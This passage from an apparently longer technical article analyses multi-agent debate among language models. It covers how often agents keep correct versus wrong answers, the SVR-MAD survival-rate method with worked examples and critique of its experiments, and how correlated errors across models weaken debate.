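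Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of uncounted changes, because a wrong answer can only change to the correct one. Suppose accuracy is $p$ before debate and $q$ after it, and agents abandon a share $a$ of correct answers and $b$ of wrong ones. Then

$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)b,$$

and the likelihood ratio is $(1-a)/(1-b)$. If agents abandon no correct answers, this equals $(1-p)/(1-q)$, the error rate before debate divided by the error rate after it. When most answers are correct from the start and accuracy rises, that value is the minimum. Any loss of correct answers would mean that the agents had corrected even more wrong ones.

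In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) tested debate between two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and the other checked its reasoning. If they disagreed, the debate continued for up to four responses in total. In disputed cases, debate changed wrong answers to correct ones far more often than the reverse.

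Accuracy in this experiment rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. By the formula, the ratios for an answer that came through the whole procedure were at least 1.50 and 1.75, respectively. These ratios include answers that the second model accepted at once, so the ratios for disputed answers alone could differ. Stated confidence was much less useful, because the models were generally about as confident in wrong answers as in correct ones.

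Panels of identical models produced the opposite result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked model judges which of two statements about a scientific or technological topic was true. Prompts first gave each judge either a correct or a false general belief about the topic. Each judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and discussed the question with the other judges. The table shows how often minority judges switched sides during this discussion in panels that did not have to reach a consensus.

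| Panel | Correct minority judges that switched | Wrong minority judges that switched | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% | 0.90 |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% | 0.91 |
| Three judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% | 1.10 |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% | 1.23 |

The ratios are exact because there were only two possible answers. If an answer has a 50% probability of being correct, a judge keeping it while in the minority lowers that probability to about 47% or 48% in a panel of identical judges and raises it to 52% or 55% in a mixed panel. This difference between panels was statistically clear with seven judges but not with three.

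Carro and colleagues induced false beliefs by instructing judges to argue from them, so the judges may have kept wrong answers partly because they were following the prompt. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. Still, the experiment is a clear case in which stability was slight evidence against correctness.

The same study suggests that keeping an answer is better evidence of correctness in people. Human judges who read the debates improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. The formula gives them a ratio of 1.35 to 1.38 if they gave up no more than half of their correct answers. Among model judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, for a ratio of at least 1.58. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, so its ratio could be above or below 1.

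### Measuring the ratio for a particular agent

The ratios above vary too much to reuse one from another experiment. The safest approach is to collect disputed questions with known answers, challenge the agent on them the same way it will be challenged in use, and count how many correct answers and how many wrong answers it keeps.

Suppose an agent keeps 180 of 200 correct answers and 35 of 50 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.70, or 1.29. With $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong answers, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately

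$$\sqrt{\frac{1-k_c}{n_c k_c}+\frac{1-k_w}{n_w k_w}},$$

which is 0.096 here and gives a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.55. The 50 wrong answers account for 94% of the variance. An accurate agent makes few mistakes, so measuring its ratio well takes either many questions or harder ones, and the ratio on harder questions may be different. The formula also assumes one challenge per question.

The calibration should include a control that re-asks the question without a challenger. For the GPT-4o agents in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, re-asking alone gives a ratio of 1.38, and many of the ratios from debates are no higher. If an agent's ratio is the same with and without a challenger, re-asking provides the same evidence with less computation.

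### People who resist social influence

Research on human groups provides a precedent. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed an experiment in which 144 people, in groups of 12, estimated quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each person made a private estimate, saw either the whole group's estimates or their average, and then estimated again.

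Because the answers were numbers, people could move part of the way towards the group. Madirolas and de Polavieja measured this with a social weight,

$$w=\frac{\log x_2-\log x_1}{\log x_s-\log x_1},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a person's first and second estimates and $x_s$ summarises the group's estimates. Suppose someone first estimates 700 km and the group's value is 302 km. Staying at 700 gives a weight of 0, moving to 302 gives 1, and moving to 460 gives 0.5. Many people had weights near 0 or near 1.

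The crowd's geometric mean estimate of the border's length was 302 km, while the true length is 734 km. Madirolas and de Polavieja removed people one by one, starting with those who had the highest weights. They then averaged the results from the remaining subgroups that differed significantly from the crowd, counting the most significant ones most. This gave 714 km, which is 3% too low, and two variants gave 689 and 780 km. Another method, which looked for a cluster of resistant people, improved the estimate less, giving between 422 and 512 km. Methods that used people's declared confidence did not improve the group's estimates.

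The border is a favourable example because the crowd's estimate was off by 59% and the people who resisted happened to be much closer. People who resist can improve an estimate only when their answers differ from the crowd's in the direction of the correct answer.

The comparison with language models is also imperfect. People in a group know different things, and someone who has seen the border on a map has a good reason to ignore the group's low average. Copies of one model share the same knowledge, and their answers differ mainly because of randomness in their output. This may help explain why stability was a worse guide to correctness in Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models than in their mixed panels.

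### When giving some answers more weight helps

A debate could give more influence to agents that are confident or hard to persuade. In the model of Choi and colleagues, each peer's answer adds one to that answer's weight, and debate leaves the expected belief in the correct answer unchanged. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modify this model so that a peer's confidence determines how much its answer adds. They show that belief then tends to drift towards the correct answer, provided that confidence is positively correlated with correctness.

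For example, an agent might give a weight of 5 to the correct answer and 5 to a wrong one, and read an answer from one peer that is right half the time.

| Peer's confidence when right | Peer's confidence when wrong | Belief after a right peer | Belief after a wrong peer | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6/11 | 5/11 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 7/12 | 5/11 | 51.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 6/11 | 5/12 | 48.1% |

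When the peer is more confident in its wrong answers, weighting makes the result worse than treating all answers equally.

Stated confidence often fails to meet this condition by a useful margin. In *The Cost of Consensus*, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness before debate was only 0.02 to 0.17, depending on the model, and 79–96% of the confidence scores were the maximum of 100. Zhu and colleagues therefore train their model to report better confidence. If $w$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is proportional to $\log w$ when the answer is correct and $\log(1-w)$ when it is wrong. Before scaling, a wrong answer scores −2.3 at 90% confidence and −0.7 at 50%. A further reward for correct answers trains the model to use its peers' confidence.

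Zhu and colleagues also start debates from a more varied set of answers, which makes it more likely that at least one is correct. On six benchmarks, their methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote.

The same reasoning applies if the weight comes from survival instead of confidence. For a single challenge, the covariance between keeping an answer and being correct is

$$P(\text{correct})\,P(\text{wrong})\,(k_c-k_w),$$

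which is positive exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1. For minority judges in the identical panels of Carro and colleagues, where the ratio was about 0.9, giving more weight to those who kept their answers would have favoured the wrong side.

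## Using the survival rate to choose an answer

When agents disagree, a program could challenge all of them and return the answer with the highest survival rate, but the number of debates grows quickly. If six agents split three, two and one among three answers, and each reads the response of every peer that disagrees with it, the group needs 22 debates. SVR-MAD, the method for which Jiang and colleagues devised the survival rate, avoids most of these debates by testing the most promising agent first and stopping as soon as one passes.

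### The procedure

The steps are as follows:

1. Each agent answers alone, and the program gives it an initial score from a pre-debate signal.
2. The agent with the highest score becomes the receiver.
3. From the agents whose original answers differ from the receiver's, the program picks the $S$ with the highest scores as challengers.
4. The receiver debates each challenger separately. It reads one opposing response and answers again, and the program records whether it kept its original answer.
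5. The receiver's survival rate replaces its score.
6. If the receiver has faced at least $C$ challengers and kept its answer every time, the program returns that answer and stops.
7. Otherwise the program goes back to step 2 with the new scores, until its budget runs out.
8. If no agent has passed by then, the agents vote. Each votes for the answer it gave most often after its debates, and its original answer breaks a tie.

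Jiang and colleagues ran this on two open-weight models, setting both $S$ and $C$ to 2 for GPT-OSS-120B and to 3 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The acceptance rule requires at least $C$ challengers because a single kept answer is enough to give a survival rate of 1.

The budget is $S(k+m)$ debates, where $k$ is the number of different original answers and $m$ is the number of agents that gave the most common one. Each round uses up to $S$ debates, so the program can run $k+m$ rounds, enough to test one agent for each answer and then every agent in the largest group. Jiang and colleagues say that this simple rule worked well and that a more principled one might reduce computation further.

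Any answer the program accepts early is one of the agents' original answers. If all six agents start out wrong, only the fallback vote can produce the correct answer, and only if some agents found it during their debates. Ordinary debate is not limited to the original answers.

### Two runs with six agents

Suppose six agents give the answers A, A, A, B, B and C, and the program uses their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the initial score. (The letters here stand for answers, and the agents have numbers.)

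| Agent | Answer | Initial score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 |
| 2 | A | 0.70 |
| 3 | A | 0.60 |
| 4 | B | 0.85 |
| 5 | B | 0.65 |
| 6 | C | 0.75 |

There are three different answers, and the largest group has three members. With $S = 2$, the budget is therefore 2 × (3 + 3) = 12 debates, or six rounds.

Agent 1 has the highest score, so it becomes the receiver. Agents 4, 5 and 6 disagree with it, and agents 4 and 6 have the highest scores of the three, so they become the challengers. If agent 1 keeps answer A after reading each challenger's response, its survival rate is 1, and the program returns A after two debates.

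Now suppose agent 1 keeps A against agent 6 but switches to B after reading agent 4. Its survival rate is 0, which becomes its score. Agent 4 now has the highest score, at 0.85, and becomes the receiver. Four agents disagree with it, and the program picks agent 6 (0.75) and agent 2 (0.70) to challenge it. If agent 4 keeps B both times, the program returns B after four debates, although a plain vote would have returned A. The method is most useful in cases like this, provided B is correct.

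If agent 4 also changes its answer, the program tests agent 6 and then the others. Suppose no agent passes in six rounds. Agent 1 gave B after one debate and A after the other, so its original answer breaks the tie and it votes for A.

### Details to check before reusing the method

In the example, the program compared agent 1's survival rate of 0 with agent 4's stated confidence of 0.85. These numbers measure different things, and the comparison gives a sensible result only because their scales happen to be similar. Jiang and colleagues don't say which pre-debate signal they used or whether they rescaled it, and the choice can change the whole search.

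For example, the lowest token log-likelihood is never positive and might be −3 for a typical response. An agent that changed its answer in every debate has a survival rate of −1, so it would rank above every untested agent at −3. The program would keep choosing it as the receiver until the budget ran out and the agents voted, even though an agent that has changed its answer once can never regain a perfect survival rate. If the initial scores were instead confidences from 0 to 100, an untested agent at 60 would rank above one with a perfect survival rate of 1.

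The printed algorithm and the text also update the score differently. The algorithm adds an undefined quantity $\ell(\text{Outcome})$ to the receiver's score after each debate, while the text replaces the score with the survival rate. Suppose $\ell$ is +1 for a kept answer and −1 for a changed one. If agent 1 keeps A once and abandons it once, addition leaves its score at 0.90, so it stays the receiver and faces agents 4 and 6 again. Replacement sets its score to 0, and agent 4 becomes the receiver. Addition could be exactly Bayes' rule if the initial score were the log prior odds and $\ell$ the log likelihood ratio. But the acceptance rule that Jiang and colleagues describe, a perfect record against $C$ challengers, fits replacement.

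A third problem arises when the agents nearly agree. In a five-to-one split, each agent in the majority has only one peer that disagrees with it, so it can't face two different challengers. If a repeat debate with the same dissenter counts as another challenge, the agent passes by resisting much the same argument twice. If it doesn't count, no agent in the majority can pass, and only the dissenter is eligible for early acceptance. With $C = 3$, the problem also affects four-to-two splits. The experiments allowed every method to stop after one round if at least five agents clearly agreed, which may have settled many of these cases, but it's unclear how that rule applies to a method that tests one receiver at a time.

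Anyone who reuses SVR-MAD should check these three points in its public code. Problems like these are common. According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, studies are hard to compare because their results mix the effect of the debate mechanism with that of unstated design choices.

### Whether the survival rate finds the correct agent

Jiang and colleagues tested the signal alone before testing the whole method, using the same comparison that showed pre-debate signals to be weak on hard questions. The questions came from IMO-AnswerBench (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*), a set of 400 problems from past mathematical olympiads. Experts altered the problems so that models couldn't rely on memory, and each has a short answer that is easy to check. The table shows how often the top-ranked agent was correct when only one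 or two of the six agents were.

| Correct agents out of six | Random pick | Strongest pre-debate signal | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 33% | roughly 45–60% | 68–78% |
| One | 17% | about 25% and 34% | 47–49% |

The ranges cover the two models. The column for the strongest pre-debate signal is calculated from the survival rate's reported lead over that signal, which was 18–23 percentage points when two agents were correct and 15–22 when one was.

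This is the best evidence that the survival rate is useful for choosing an answer. When only one agent in six is correct, a majority vote will usually miss it, but the survival rate ranked that agent first almost half the time. The debates were also one-to-one, so the correct agent never faced several peers at once.

The correct agent may even have been at a disadvantage. Suppose the other five agents share one wrong answer and every disagreeing pair debates. The correct agent has to keep its answer in all five debates for a perfect score, which happens 59% of the time if it keeps its answer in 90% of debates. Each wrong agent has to keep its answer in only one debate. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many debates each agent had in this test or how they broke ties, so it is hard to tell how much this mattered.

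However, the test has no control in which agents are asked the question again without a challenger, so some of the survival rate's lead could arise because correct answers are more stable anyway. Ranking by how often each agent repeats its answer in that control would show how much of the lead this explains.

### Testing the count against confidence after debate

The survival rate also had to do better than other signals from the same debates. One option is to ask an agent how confident it is after reading its challengers. ConfMAD, which *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) adapts as a baseline, uses this approach and returns the answer of the agent with the highest confidence after debate.

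The survival rate, which counts kept answers, gave higher accuracy than averaging the receiver's certainty after its debates, on both the olympiad problems and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions. Jiang and colleagues varied the acceptance threshold for each measure of certainty so that the program accepted between 10% and 90% of answers early, and none matched the survival rate's accuracy at any threshold. With the same number of tokens, the survival rate was more accurate than the best certainty measure by 8.75 points on the olympiad problems and 2.25 points on HLE.

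On the olympiad problems, the gap at equal compute is about 26 questions out of 297, which is fairly convincing. On HLE it is about six out of 267. Jiang and colleagues ran this comparison only with GPT-OSS-120B, and they didn't test having the receiver answer again without a challenger. The comparison therefore supports counting kept answers over measuring confidence, but it doesn't show how much the challenge itself contributes.

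### Accuracy and cost

The main experiment compared SVR-MAD with four other methods, all starting from the same six initial responses:

- Self-consistency takes a majority vote among the six responses, with no debate.
- GroupDebate puts the agents into random groups of three. Agents share full responses within their group and only final answers outside it.
- SID-ET skips debate when one agent's lowest token log-likelihood is high enough, and otherwise lets every agent read every other. It comes from the work of Chen and colleagues on self-signals.
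- S²-MAD removes communication between agents that already give the same answer.

The table shows accuracy in percent, with the average number of tokens per question, in thousands, in brackets. The HLE questions are multiple-choice and contain no images or mathematics.

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad | GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | DeepSeek-V3.1, olympiad | DeepSeek-V3.1, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 36.7 (45.4) | 13.9 (14.1) | 31.8 (20.2) | 14.1 (9.8) |
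| GroupDebate | 41.8 (164.1) | 20.2 (111.0) | 40.1 (234.6) | 14.9 (108.7) |
| SID-ET | 38.7 (85.5) | 17.2 (39.6) | 33.8 (103.0) | 14.1 (33.7) |
| S²-MAD | 42.1 (131.4) | 21.0 (67.7) | 36.8 (154.7) | 16.7 (71.7) |
| SVR-MAD | 42.8 (82.1) | 21.4 (39.1) | 41.5 (91.7) | 16.7 (30.3) |

SVR-MAD used 38–61% fewer tokens than the most accurate rival in each column. The saving on debate itself was probably larger, because the totals appear to include the initial responses, which every method needs. Subtracting the tokens used by self-consistency from both totals leaves a saving of 53–67%.

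Most of the saving comes from running fewer debates. If all six agents read one another's responses, a single round needs 30 transfers. SVR-MAD averaged between 5.3 and 8.9 transfers per question, 48–75% fewer than the most accurate rival. At two or three debates per round, this is roughly two to four rounds, so the program often needed more than one receiver. The extra rounds take time as well as tokens, because the program can't choose the next receiver until the current one has finished.

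Jiang and colleagues report one accuracy figure per setting and don't separate early acceptances from fallback votes, which makes the results harder to interpret as evidence about survival. If 90% of early acceptances were correct and most of the errors came from the vote, a user could trust an accepted answer and send the remaining questions to a stronger model. But the overall accuracy could be the same if accepted answers were only slightly more reliable than the votes.

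### Leads of a few questions

The accuracy differences between SVR-MAD and the best competing method are very small. With GPT-OSS-120B, SVR-MAD answers 127 of the 297 olympiad problems correctly (42.8%), and the competing method answers 125 (42.1%). On HLE, the counts are 57 and 56. With DeepSeek-V3.1, they are 124 and 120 on the olympiad problems and 46 each on HLE.

A lead of two questions could easily be due to chance. Suppose exactly one of the two methods was right on 30 of the 297 questions, SVR-MAD on 16 of them and S²-MAD on 14. Thirty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven 86% of the time. The agents also ran at temperature 1.0, so rerunning the experiment could reverse the order.

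The results are similar on hard problems, where one to three agents were correct before debate. SVR-MAD matched or beat every other method in three of the four settings. In the fourth, it was one question behind S²-MAD, which used 1.4 to 2.5 times as many tokens on these problems. SVR-MAD led by two questions overall in that fourth setting, so it must have gained three questions on problems where at least four agents were correct or none were.

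The comparison with SID-ET is more informative about accuracy. Jiang and colleagues tuned how often SID-ET skips debate to try to match SVR-MAD's accuracy without using more compute. No setting did, so they reported the one that used just more compute than SVR-MAD. With nearly equal compute, SVR-MAD answered 12 and 11 more questions correctly with GPT-OSS-120B, and 23 and 7 more with DeepSeek-V3.1. SID-ET uses token probabilities to decide whether to debate, so these results support the claim that the outcomes of debates are a better guide. But Jiang and colleagues left out the original method's message compression because it needed too much compute on models of this size. With compression, SID-ET might have been able to run more debates with the same compute.

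Self-consistency didn't get an equal budget. It used six samples per question, while SVR-MAD used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens. At the same cost per sample, SVR-MAD's tokens would have paid for about 11 to 27 samples. Extra samples may not help much on these questions, because a larger vote moves towards the model's commonest answer and that answer is often wrong. Still, the omission matters because other work shows that self-consistency can be a strong competitor:

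- *Remember and Reweight* (2026) tested a different debate method on three small models. Self-consistency was the strongest baseline on one of them once it had the same sampling budget as the debate methods, while ordinary debate came closest on the other two.
- Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, compared debate methods on questions that need several steps of reasoning. By their figures, a vote among only three samples had a higher average accuracy than standard debate for seven of ten models.

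Jiang and colleagues also didn't run standard debate, in which every agent reads every other agent's response on every question. The table therefore compares SVR-MAD with other efficient methods but doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, it loses by leaving out most of the communication.

### How the choice of questions and settings affects the result

Jiang and colleagues removed every question on which all six agents agreed before debate, leaving 297 of the 400 olympiad problems for GPT-OSS-120B and 299 for DeepSeek-V3.1. This is a reasonable way to compare debate methods, since agents that agree have no one to challenge, but the reported percentages cover only questions where the agents initially disagreed. If every method returns the shared answer on the removed questions, the lead of 0.7 points over S²-MAD shrinks to 0.5 on the full set. Overall accuracy would probably be higher than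 42.8%, and if 90% of the shared answers were correct, it would be about 55%. A survival rate also can't help on any removed questions where all six agents gave the same wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues used different acceptance thresholds for the two models because, they say, DeepSeek-V3.1's agents disagree more before debate. Their evidence is the number of questions left after they removed the unanimous ones, which was 299 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 297 for GPT-OSS-120B on the olympiad problems, and 276 and 267 on HLE. The difference of two questions on the olympiad problems is weak support for requiring 50% more challengers. They don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the threshold or report results with the two thresholds swapped. The lead over the best rival is between zero and four questions, so the choice between two thresholds could be enough to create it.

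Both benchmarks have answers that a program can compare. SVR-MAD depends on this more than a plain vote does, because it has to match answers to find challengers, record whether the receiver kept its answer, set the budget and count the fallback vote. If the agents wrote short reports instead, and a language model judged whether two reports reached the same conclusion, it could mistake equivalent reports for different ones. The program would then set up a debate between agents that agree, and the receiver would get credit for keeping a conclusion that its challenger shared.

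The tested models are also well behind current ones. In 2025, Luong and colleagues measured 37.0% on the full olympiad set for DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V3.1, and 80.0% for the best model they tested. By June 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max had reached 89.8%, according to LLM Stats' *IMO-AnswerBench* leaderboard. Six agents that are each right about 90% of the time would disagree on far fewer of these problems, so repeating the experiment with a current model would require harder questions. A newer model's keep rates could also be quite different from those of the tested models, for both correct and wrong answers.

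As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of SVR-MAD and no revised version of the paper. Gao and colleagues cite SVR-MAD as a way to reduce the computation that debate requires, but they don't test it. Their own method reduces computation by finding the earliest step at which the agents' reasoning conflicts and having them debate only the reasoning up to that step.

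### The limits of a perfect record

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a higher acceptance threshold would let fewer wrong answers through. How much this helps depends on how often an agent keeps its wrong answers when challenged. If challenges are independent, an agent that keeps a wrong answer through one challenge 80% of the time keeps it through two 64% of the time (0.8²) and through three 51% of the time (0.8³).

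| Chance of keeping the answer in one debate | Passes two challenges | Passes three | Passes five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |

A threshold of two or three challenges works well for an agent that keeps a wrong answer only half the time per challenge. If the agent keeps wrong answers 80% of the time, most of them will pass. Raising the threshold to five would reject two-thirds of those wrong answers, but it would also reject 41% of the correct answers from an agent that keeps correct answers 90% of the time. With six agents, an answer can face five different challengers only if a single agent holds it.

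The search makes the problem worse because the program stops at the first agent that passes, so each additional wrong agent gives it another chance to accept a wrong answer. If each wrong agent has a 64% chance of passing two challenges, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 87% with two wrong agents and 95% with three.

The order of testing can matter more than the difference in keep rates. Suppose the threshold is two, a correct agent keeps its answer 90% of the time, and a wrong agent does so 80% of the time.

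| Agent tested first | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Neither accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct agent | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| The wrong agent | 29% | 64% | 7% |

The survival rate replaces the pre-debate signal in the tested agent's score, but the signal can still determine the result because it decides which agent is tested first. A program that tested one agent for each distinct answer before accepting any would depend less on the initial ranking, but it would use more tokens, particularly on questions where the agents give many different answers.

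No single threshold suits every model. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Ministral-3-8B agents gave up 70% of their correct answers in group debate on GSM-Hard. An agent that gave them up at the same rate in each one-to-one debate would keep a correct answer through two challenges only 9% of the time. An agent that changed its answers as rarely as that study's Qwen2.5-32B teams would keep them through almost any number of challenges, whether they were right or wrong.

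The prompt can matter just as much, and Jiang and colleagues list it among the things their method may depend on. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. At those rates, if challenges are independent, the model would pass a threshold of two 85% of the time with the first prompt and 1% with the second.

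The rule also treats every change of answer as disqualifying, however often the agent changes its answers. For an agent that keeps 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, one change halves the odds that the answer is correct, and it takes about six kept answers to restore them. A single change is therefore strong evidence against this agent's answer, and a strict rule makes sense. But if an agent keeps only 40% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, one change lowers the odds by a third and one kept answer quadruples them. An answer that this agent kept in two debates out of three is far more likely to be correct than it was before the debates, yet SVR-MAD would reject it and might instead accept one from an agent that rarely changes its answers. *Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids an all-or-nothing test by scoring the sequence of answers over the whole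 debate. With the survival rate, the simplest remedy is to weight each kept or changed answer by the agent's measured likelihood ratio.

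## When challengers share the same error

A survival rate can count a challenge only if two agents disagree. In the arithmetic example, agents B and C both take 3 × 27 to be 71 and both answer 256, so neither gives the other a reason to check the multiplication. The survival rate then fails in three steps:

1. Agents with the same wrong answer never challenge each other.
2. A wrong agent therefore meets fewer objections. Those it does meet may be weak, because the remaining challengers can share part of its mistake.
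3. The wrong answer survives for lack of opposition, and its survival rate can be as high as that of an answer that withstood strong objections.

If all the agents agree, nobody debates and the survival rate is undefined. Jiang and colleagues left such questions out of their experiments.

### Fewer objections and weaker ones

Suppose six copies of one model answer a question to which the model tends to give a particular wrong answer. The table shows how much opposition an agent that gives that answer can expect from its five peers.

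| Chance that each copy gives the wrong answer | Average number of dissenting peers | No dissenter | At least two dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 81% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | 26% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 2% |

Agents test an error less often when the model favours it more strongly. Requiring two different challengers would prevent early acceptance of most of these wrong answers, but also of correct answers that nearly all the agents share.

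A single dissenting agent doesn't give much protection either. If five agents answer 256 and one answers 246, each of the five faces only one challenge. Even if each has just an independent 50% chance of keeping its answer, there is a 97% chance that at least one finishes with a perfect record.

An objection can also be weak because the challenger shares the receiver's mistake. Suppose agent D, like B, calculates 3 × 27 as 71, but also calculates 15 × 21 as 325 instead of 315. D's answer of 266 differs from B's 256, so D can challenge B. B finds D's error in 15 × 21 and reasonably keeps 256. The debate tested only the correct part of B's working, because D had made the same error in 3 × 27.

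### How often two agents are wrong together

Error correlation is the degree to which two agents tend to be wrong on the same questions. To measure it, mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and compute the ordinary correlation $\rho$ between the two agents' marks. If the agents are wrong on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the questions, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

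*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, since the square root is the product of the two standard deviations.

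If two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 15.3%, and the chance that one agent is wrong when the other is wrong rises from 30% to 51%. Two wrong agents give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, so on such questions each agent would leave about half of the other's mistakes unchallenged.

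Copies of one model can have highly correlated errors even though each copy draws its answer independently. Suppose a model is wrong 90% of the time on a third of the questions and always right on the rest. Its overall error rate is 30%. Two copies are both wrong on 27% of all questions (0.9²/3), compared with 9% if their errors were uncorrelated. The correlation is (0.27 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.86. Drawing the answers independently does little to lower it because both copies' errors fall on the same third of the questions.

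Error rates alone don't show how useful a challenger will be. Gorbett and colleagues describe two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Their joint error rate is 0.5% if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 5%. The less accurate model would then be wrong whenever the other was, so it would never expose the other's mistakes.

One study tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets. It read each model's verdict on a claim with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Disagreement between models exposed only 39% or 43% of the more accurate model's mistakes, depending on the type of probe. Because the models judged fixed claims rather than working out and defending answers, these figures are only a rough guide to debates.

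### The effective number of challengers

The same problem affects how much a series of challenges is worth. Five challengers that tend to make the same mistakes provide less evidence than five independent ones. A formula from survey statistics, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to panels of language models, gives the effective number of independent challengers as

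$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Five challengers whose errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent challengers. Adding more challengers with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 in this case.

| Challengers | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
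| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The formula gives the number of independent agents whose average error rate would vary from question to question as much as the correlated group's does. It assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated and that all the agents are about equally accurate. Kohli checks the first assumption by dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, a method that allows correlations to differ between pairs.

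The formula is at best a rule of thumb for survival rates. Suppose an agent is 1.5 times as likely to keep a correct answer as a wrong one in a single challenge. If the answer survives five independent challenges, the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁵ = 7.6, which raises a 50% probability of being correct to 88%. If the five challenges count as only 1.7 independent ones, the ratio is about 2 and the probability about 66%. But error correlation is only a proxy for the relevant correlation, which is between the outcomes of challenges to the same answer. Two agents may often be wrong on the same questions and still raise different objections.

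Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, or 2.16 by the eigenvalue method. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent models with the same error patterns. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

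When the nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. That is far better than their overall accuracy, so agreement was informative, but it is well below the near certainty that agreement among nine independent judges would provide. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

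Even accurate pairwise correlations can miss failures that affect a whole group. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models and finds that, on open-ended tasks, the share of questions every model gets wrong is 2.5 to 8.3 times what pairwise correlations predict. No method that chooses among the models' answers can get these questions right, including one that ranks answers by how well they survive challenge. On multiple-choice questions the share was close to zero, even for GPQA questions, some of which every model got wrong in open-ended form. With so many models and so few options, at least one model will probably pick the right option, if only by luck.

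### Shared errors across different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on two public leaderboards. It measures how often both models chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
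| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this excess is expected even from unrelated models, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting and succeed more with some than with others. But two agents that choose the same wrong answer won't challenge each other in a debate, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

The earlier example had two agents with error rates of 30% and a correlation of 0.3. Combined with the Helm figure, it implies that when the receiver is wrong, a given peer has the same wrong answer 31% of the time, a different wrong answer 20% of the time, and the right answer 49% of the time. With independent errors and random choices among three wrong options, the figures would be 10%, 20% and 70%. Correlated errors therefore make a wrong agent much less likely to meet a peer that can correct it.

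Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for other factors, models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Sharing an architecture added 8 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One likely reason is that better models have stopped making easy, idiosyncratic mistakes. Another is that the answer key is sometimes wrong, so two models that are both right appear to share an error. The models in this study are now old, but if the pattern has continued, today's agents will make fewer errors and be more likely to make the same ones when they are wrong.

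### Agreement as a confidence signal

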